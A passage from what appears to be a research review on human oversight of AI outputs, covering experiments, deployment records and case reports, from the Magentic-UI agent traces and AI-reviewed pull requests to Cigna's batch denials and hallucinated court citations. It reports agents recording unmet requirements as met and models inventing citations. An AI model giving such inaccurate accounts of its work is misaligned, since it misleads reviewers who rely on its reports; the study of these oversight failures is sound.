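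The message counts do not prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if the conversations help. But the idea that people used it fits the results of a second task, in which they had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. Hardly anyone could have known those answers beforehand, and the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy.

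#### Two procedures that did not help

Recchia and colleagues then tested two procedures of their own, using questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5. Half also read the model's arguments for each answer, much like a short debate.

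The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, which is what people would have scored by accepting every answer. People who only talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the model.

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read an answer from GPT-4, and researched it online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, or some 16 hours per person in total. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

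Those with the research questions chose the correct option 73 per cent of the time and those without them 74 per cent. Based on the published averages and spreads, any benefit was probably no more than about 1 percentage point. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so 16 hours of checking again left people no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was correct. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One participant reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

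A search that finds no mistake is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the search would probably have found a mistake had there been one. Searches based on GPT-4's own research questions often would not have. Specialists judged that only 39 per cent of the questions it wrote for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to these simple procedures and to judges without expert knowledge. A referee would have a better idea of where to look. But if the agency's AI wrote the checklist for reviewing its own drafts, a referee could complete every item, find nothing wrong and become more confident in a bad ruling.

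### Reading the record of an AI agent

Some AI systems, called *agents*, carry out a task over many steps, such as opening websites and filling in forms. Besides the final answer, a reviewer may see a *trace*, which records the agent's steps and the reasons it gave for them. A long trace contains a lot of evidence, but the reviewer has to find the one step that matters.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology company reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a list of steps with summaries and screenshots.

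One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A *citation* summary described the result in sentences with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made:

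| Display | Wrong outputs that participants identified | Correct outputs that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each display was used with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart displayed the process most prominently. An agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price.

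For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each reviewed four outputs with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the outputs were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
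| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, participants made two more correct judgments out of 48. Based on the published averages, they wrongly rejected two correct outputs with the old display and none with the new one, which accounts for the whole gain. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs (54 per cent) with either display, so this small study found no improvement in the catch rate.

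It may have helped people find errors sooner, but the confidence interval includes no difference. The evidence that it made people who missed an error more confident is slightly stronger, though that interval starts almost at zero. Higher confidence could do harm in an office if people who feel sure of a wrong answer do not ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green check marks contributed. They added these marks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark. Participants then saw the agent's mistake repeated as what looked like independent confirmation.

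The list of assumptions seems more promising because it shows reviewers choices they might otherwise never consider. Participants also wanted to know which sources the agent had not consulted and what it had searched for but not found. For Nevada's referees, the equivalent would be a list of witnesses whose testimony the draft does not mention, as long as the agency compiled the list from the hearing record rather than the draft.

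### Which results might transfer

The table brings the experiments together. The last column says whether anyone is known to have tested the same idea elsewhere:

| Intervention | Setting | Sample | Effect | Tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Photographs of meals | 199 crowdworkers | Correct when the AI was wrong: 27%, against 8%; no overall gain | Yes, on heart sounds, without success |
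| Answering first (Schlicker and colleagues) | Heart sounds | 48 physicians and students | Correct when the AI was always wrong: 52%, against 65% | Yes, it was one of the designs in the meal experiment |
| Accuracy statement and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | Written medical cases | 72 physicians | 7.6 points higher | No known repeat |
| Explanations (Columbia DBMI) | Medical diagnosis | Laypeople and physicians | Laypeople: about 13% better when the AI was right, 21% worse when it was wrong | Related experiments disagree about physicians |
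| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Law, surgery, Lojban | 192 online participants | 73% correct, against 75% for the AI alone | No known repeat of this version |
| AI-written research questions (Recchia and colleagues) | Law, surgery, Lojban | 106 freelancers | 73% correct, against 74% | No known repeat |
| New trace display (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Web tasks | 12 technology employees | 77% correct, against 73%; same catch rate | No known repeat |

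Only cognitive forcing has been clearly tested in a second setting, and the results conflict. The table cannot show whether the other interventions would have the same effect among benefits referees. The best result for catching errors comes from people who chose food in photographs, and the largest gain among professionals comes from a single trial in which the researchers wrote the errors.

An agency can get some evidence of whether an intervention will work in its own setting before running a trial, because each intervention depends on a condition the agency can check separately. A traffic light, for example, depends on other models detecting the system's real mistakes. The agency could run those models on past drafts it knows are wrong and count how many they flag. If they flag few, redesigning the light will not help.

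Having referees answer before they see the AI's draft works only if they can decide cases correctly on their own and keep a correct answer when the draft contradicts it. The agency could test this by having some referees record their own rulings on old appeals, then showing them the drafts and counting how often they switch from a right ruling to a wrong one. Counting only the first answers in the heart-sound study would have made cognitive forcing look much better.

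## Records from deployed systems

A review step in daily use leaves records of thousands of decisions about real people, which researchers can use to study how reviewers behave when they are busy and the cases matter. Unlike laboratory experiments, these records usually don't include a list of which outputs were wrong, so researchers can rarely use them alone to calculate what share of the wrong outputs reviewers caught.

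### Approval rates and review times

Two referees with the same approval rate can catch very different shares of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI gets 50 of every 1,000 drafts wrong, and two Nevada referees each review 1,000 drafts and approve 95 per cent of them. If one rejects exactly the 50 wrong drafts and the other rejects 50 at random, the first catches every error and the second catches only two or three, about 5 per cent. A rise in the approval rate is also ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the referees may have stopped reading the drafts.

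Review times are also hard to interpret. In the experiment with emissions figures, people spent as long on correct figures as on wrong ones. A reviewer may approve a draft quickly because the evidence was clear, or slowly because they left it open while doing something else.

Logs can also miss reviews. Software developers usually propose a change to a program in a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before anyone *merges* it into the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular open-source projects, and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Someone may still have read the code without leaving a comment. Counting comments would overstate human review, since agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments.

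To tell good overrides from bad ones, researchers need separate evidence of the right answer. They may be able to wait for the outcome, recalculate a faulty score or ask specialists to re-examine the case.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Some courts give the judge an algorithm's prediction of whether the defendant will commit misconduct, such as missing a hearing. When a judge overrides the prediction and releases a defendant, the defendant's later conduct helps to show whether the override was wise, but nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if the judge overrides the prediction and jails them.

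Researchers can estimate how many jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released by comparing judges who handle similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 people whom the algorithm recommends releasing. One judge releases them all, and 15 commit misconduct. The other jails 20 and releases 80, of whom 12 commit misconduct. If the two groups are alike, about three of the 20 jailed people would have committed misconduct if released. That is 15 per cent, the same rate as in the whole group, so the second judge did no better than choosing at random. If only six of the 80 had committed misconduct, about nine of the 20 would have done so if released, and the judge would have chosen well.

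Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed quasi-experimental methods for this problem and applied them to bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. A court that wanted to reserve overrides for those judges would need enough past cases to distinguish skill from luck.

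An override that looks bad by this measure may also be deliberate, because judges can have aims besides preventing misconduct. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined how sentencing for serious crimes changed after Virginia adopted risk scores. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had other goals. For instance, a judge might consider a very young defendant less blameworthy despite a high score.

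In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But in the published version, they detected neither an improvement in public safety nor a fall in imprisonment. The study design measures the combined effect of the scores and the judges' discretion, so it cannot show which individual overrides were good or bad.

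A recommendation can also influence a judge beyond the information it contains. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits another crime.

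Elections provide a rare test of accountability outside the laboratory. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges presumably knew roughly what voters wanted, and in Tetlock's experiments people who knew their audience's views moved towards them instead of thinking harder.

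### Wrong scores in a child-welfare office

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether to *screen in* the report for investigation or screen it out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a tool that calculates risk scores for every child in a report and shows the worker the highest. The worker also knows what the caller said and can consult the family's records. If the score for a child's risk of needing placement outside the home is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

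The tool sometimes miscalculated information about a family's earlier contact with child-welfare services, which gave the researchers a set of known errors that they had not planted. If the tool displayed a score of 5 when the correct inputs would have produced a 15, a worker who screened in the report anyway was right to override it, at least by the tool's own standard.

Call workers did not simply follow the faulty scores. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they could look up the correct history in the county's data systems and took it into account. They also used their experience and outside information to screen in reports with low scores.

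This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can resist an AI's mistakes in real work, but it does not show that the workers knew the scores were faulty. They may have relied on the records and given every score little weight. To tell which, researchers have to check whether workers departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that a child was in danger.

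### Warnings about medicines

Hospital prescribing software often warns a doctor that an order could interact with another medicine or cause an allergic reaction. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. Even a high override rate can be appropriate. If 950 of 1,000 warnings concern combinations that are harmless for the patient, for example, a doctor may be right to override 95 per cent of the warnings.

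A pharmacist or another doctor can examine the patient records for a sample of overridden medication warnings and judge whether each override was appropriate. This works better if the examiner does not know what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless. The examiner should also look at some of the warnings that doctors obeyed, since cancelling a medicine the patient needed can do harm too.

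Doctors who see frequent irrelevant warnings may learn to dismiss all warnings, which is known as *alert fatigue*. The override rate would then stay high even if the software improved, and only reviewing individual cases would show that doctors had begun to override warnings that mattered.

### Fewer readers for most mammograms

In the AI group of the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, the AI's score determined which mammograms got the standard reading by two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, the highest score. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support, so their readings were not independent of it.

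Early results left some doubt about whether this found more cancers. Among the first 80,033 women, Sánchez reports, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The full trial found a clearer difference, and researchers have since followed the women to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The latest figures, from January 2026, are:

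| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, and it did, but it did not show that the AI reduced interval cancers.

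The catch rate rose significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, mostly because screening found more cancers. It would still have reached about 78 per cent if the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76. The gain would matter less if many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes this as unlikely, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

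Together with the 44 per cent fall in reading workload, this is strong evidence that an organisation can sometimes reduce human checking without catching fewer errors, if it directs the checking well. But the trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing which cases get a second reader from the benefit of the on-screen support.

The rule also depends on the AI giving high scores to the cancers that one radiologist might miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer of two versions gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the screening images for more than half of those interval cancers. Some were probably too small to see at the time, but others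 may be cases that mislead both people and the AI.

Another Swedish project, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both human readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gave a high enough score, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design kept the AI from influencing the first readings but did not save the second radiologist's time.

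### Colonoscopies without the AI

Bainbridge warned that operators who hand a task to a machine lose the skill they need to supervise it. The best-known recent evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which in late 2021 introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres used it on some days but not on others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

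Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

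The study was observational, and Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The later group also had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that difference alone would have raised the detection rate instead of lowering it. Other differences between the groups may have mattered, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

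Workload is another possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months; they may only have changed their habits.

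van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call such a change *skill reallocation*. Doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

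Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses. They also argued that a trial could overstate the benefit of AI if the doctors in it were already used to working with it. For example, doctors might find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they ever use AI and, once they are used to it, in 32 per cent with AI and 22 per cent without. A trial at that stage would show a gain of 10 percentage points from AI, although detection with AI would be only 4 points higher than before AI was introduced.

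A later Norwegian trial gives a less worrying picture. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI's removal |
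|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial does not rule out a meaningful loss. The less experienced doctors' examinations before and after using the AI were about 17 months apart on average, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

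Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once people have to work alone again. A Nevada referee who decides some appeals from a draft and others without one is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

### Twice as many pull requests

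In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

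The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice the load:

| Share of pull requests | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

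The number of pull requests that people commented on still rose, because the total had grown so much. But if these shares and the growth in volume are measured from roughly the same starting point, the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

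A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read it carefully. But if reviewers had examined the extra code as closely as before, we would expect at least some extra comments.

Overall turnaround times improved because more code bypassed thorough human review, so a manager who watched only those times could have missed this change. At the peak in 2025, the company finished 90 per cent of its merged pull requests within about 66 hours, and that time then fell. For pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth in volume.

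#### What a flat revert rate means

The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it does make a large increase in obvious failures unlikely.

Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and choose to undo the whole change. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 merged changes are faulty and developers revert 10 of them, a rate of 1 per cent. If the number of faulty changes later doubles to 40 in 1,000, developers may still revert only 10 because they fix the others in new pull requests or have not noticed them yet. The revert rate would still be 1 per cent.

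Bug fixes could reveal some of the other faults. He and colleagues estimate that, with the level of AI use seen in April 2026, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. They had no data on whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written change, but new features increased by almost as much, which suggests that developers were busier in general rather than fixing the AI's mistakes. None of these measures detects working code that will be hard to change later.

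A flat revert rate could mean that the lost human reviews had been catching few serious errors, or that the AI reviewers caught those errors instead. To find out, the company would need to measure which errors each kind of reviewer detects, for example by planting some deliberately.

The merge rate is even less informative, because weaker review would help keep it high. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, although the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9 to 15 per cent. That share might have risen because the company rejected more bad code or because it abandoned more unnecessary changes.

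#### Is it the AI or the person using it?

Pull requests with the company's AI label were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The fall in human review therefore seems to come from the growth in volume rather than from special trust in the AI's work.

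*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar across 224 organisations. The human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among people who direct many agents, whom the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell to 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. But the same group's rate was already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, compared with about 80 per cent for pull requests in general. Most of the difference therefore existed before the agents, although a simple comparison would attribute it to them.

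Open-source projects may be different. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that a person made with an AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. These contributors may have chosen easier tasks, but a project would normally want to check newcomers more carefully.

### Permission for an agent's actions

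A coding agent can ask the user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, which lets the user review each action. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users turned on automatic approval for the whole session about 20 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the figures, *Measuring agent autonomy*.

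These figures are shares of sessions in which the user gave up checking individual actions. They do not measure how often people approve the agent's requests, or whether they read them first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) quotes the caveat that Claude Code asks for permission by default, so some of the rise may come from users who discover a setting they would always have preferred.

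Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from about 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among the most experienced, who may have replaced approval with monitoring. That could be a sensible use of their attention when they can easily undo the agent's mistakes, but not when it might delete the only copy of a file.

Users who interrupt more often do not necessarily catch more mistakes. Experienced users may set harder tasks on which the agent fails more often, or interrupt to add an instruction they forgot. People who disliked the agent would also have quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start. Following the same people over time would remove that difference between new and experienced users.

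### Comparing the records with the experiments

The bail results fit the laboratory finding that people struggle to tell good AI advice from bad. Judges are experts, and their decisions can put someone in jail, yet most of them did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm. The elections suggest that higher stakes for the decision-maker do not solve this problem. So expertise and stakes alone probably do not explain why the Allegheny call workers handled wrong scores better than many people in experiments handle wrong advice.

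Access to separate evidence is a more plausible explanation. The call workers could look up the facts that the tool had got wrong, much as people in the meal experiment could find the missed ingredient in the photograph. Judges also have their own information, such as how a defendant behaves in court, but it may be a poor guide to what the defendant will do later. The comparison between call workers and judges is only suggestive, because their jobs differ in many other ways.

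The software records fit the prediction from Lijo's search model that people check less when checking seems less worthwhile. Reviewers with twice the load have less time for each pull request, and every comment takes time they could spend on something else. Laboratory experiments rarely create this pressure, because most give each participant a fixed number of cases and no other work. Their results may therefore overstate how much reviewers would check in a company that rewards output.

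Selection makes the records harder to interpret than the experiments. At the software company, developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the changes labelled as AI may have been safer to begin with. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it had no limit on AI spending and many new code repositories.

The records do cover long experience with the same system, which the experiments lack. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Over time, Virginia's judges appeared to use the risk scores less, while Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom. The speed of feedback may be one reason for the difference, since a developer can often run the code and see within minutes whether it works, but a judge may wait years to learn whether someone reoffended.

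## Interviews and case reports

A log can show that a developer approved a change without comment, but not whether they read the code first. Interviews can reveal some of what happened before the approval. Reports of individual failures sometimes describe a review step in enough detail to show where it failed.

### How developers check an agent's code

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use AI agents to write software. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Sixteen of the developers used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers, and they found participants through professional contacts and referrals. This sample can show how experienced users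 work with agents, but not how common their habits are among developers in general.

Much of the oversight took place before the agent wrote any code. Developers listed things it must never delete, drafted a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they described four shortcuts for it. The right-hand column gives an example of an error that each could miss:

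| Shortcut | Error it could miss |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | No test covers the case that fails |
| Skimming the code, summaries and explanations | A small mistake in an ordinary-looking line |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | Anything only an expert would notice |

Some of these shortcuts can work under the right conditions. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would review the tests instead, which may be easier to read. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into each. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although both agents can miss the same problem.

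Developers also checked more carefully when more was at stake. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations.

The main difficulty for developers was that they had not written the code. One participant spent "quite a bit of time" understanding a program just to change something as small as a font size. Asking the agent to correct a mistake created more work, because the agent might alter other parts of the code and the developer then had to review everything again. This extra work gives reviewers a reason to let a doubtful output pass. In the experiment with emissions figures, people rejected fewer figures when each rejection took extra typing.

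Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or simply a way of coping, then settled on describing them as imperfect but necessary. Their interviews are better evidence that the shortcuts were necessary than of how risky they were, because nobody checked the code for errors the developers had missed.

### Fifteen seconds per answer

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people a review task and then asked them to design a better screen for it. Six participants were from computer science and six from psychology, and all had graded student work before. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

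Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later called this inefficient and said they could not have finished that way. One said the layout of the answers made them return to old grading habits. Several felt bored, useless or unsupported.

On reflection, all four groups preferred to check only some of the answers, but the answers a reviewer checks determine which errors they can find. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, where the AI could only have been too generous, and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying. Even if the AI made both kinds of mistake equally often, the first participant would think it lenient and the second would think it harsh.

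Two groups designed a screen without an accept or reject button for each answer, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to mark every answer again. This could suit an audit of a sample, but it would not suit Nevada's referees, who must decide every appeal.

Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others. Reviewers must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act and want to do the job properly. The workshops mainly concerned reviewers' knowledge and motivation. They collected experiences and design ideas but did not count the errors that people caught.

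### Self-report and observed behaviour

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft put similar questions to a larger group for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). They surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also described shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them.

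The survey measured how much thinking people believed they had done. It cannot show that confidence in AI makes people less careful. Someone who asks an AI to reword a routine email may reasonably trust it and see little to think about, which would produce the same correlation.

Even an accurate account of a review may reveal little about its quality. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to the developer a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, but admitted to being no judge of Go. The developer may have read every line and still caught few of the errors. Similarly, most nurses on the hospital wards could truthfully have said that they double-checked medicines, but observers saw very few independent checks.

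People who admit to taking shortcuts deserve more trust than people who say they are diligent, because they have less reason to make it up. The admissions also fit the software company's records, which show a rise in approvals without comment. However, the interviews and the records come from different groups of developers, so neither directly confirms the other.

### Cigna's batches of denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large US insurer, met this requirement for some claims with a system called PXDX. The system checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off.

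Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former company doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Company documents gave an average of 1.2 seconds per claim for more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Spending two minutes on each would have taken about 4,000 hours, the workload of nearly 12 full-time doctors over those two months. Each month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled.

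It is unclear whether doctors could remove a claim from a batch and open the file. Even if they could, they would have had little reason to pick one claim over another without seeing any records.

Cigna's estimates suggest why the reviews were so short. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would then reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per rejected claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, a proper review would have cost more than it saved.

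Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It described PXDX as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings and pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" in court.

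Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. Courthouse News explains that such a ruling decides only whether the claims are plausible, not whether they are true. The judge dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v Cigna Corporation et al* lists a further order of dismissal on 13 August 2026. The dispute had still not ended, because two plaintiffs and Cigna were agreeing on a timetable in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026).

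### False citations in court filings

US lawyers may use AI to prepare court documents, but they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. In April 2026, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). The firm apologised to the judge on 18 April.

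Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) quotes the firm's apology letter at length and counts about 40 corrections across several documents, some of them to human errors. The firm required two training modules on AI and instructed lawyers in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". It admitted in the letter that its lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that a separate citation check had also missed the errors.

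The firm has not disclosed who reviewed the motion or whether it disciplined them, and it did not state in its public explanation how long they had. A spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg Law. *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the firm was considering changes to its training and review. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner caught the mistakes. They had not helped write the motion and had good reason to look for faults in it.

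In another New York case, a trademark dispute, a defence lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he ran the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He had complete control over the brief and could have looked up any case. Checking ten at random would have given him about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

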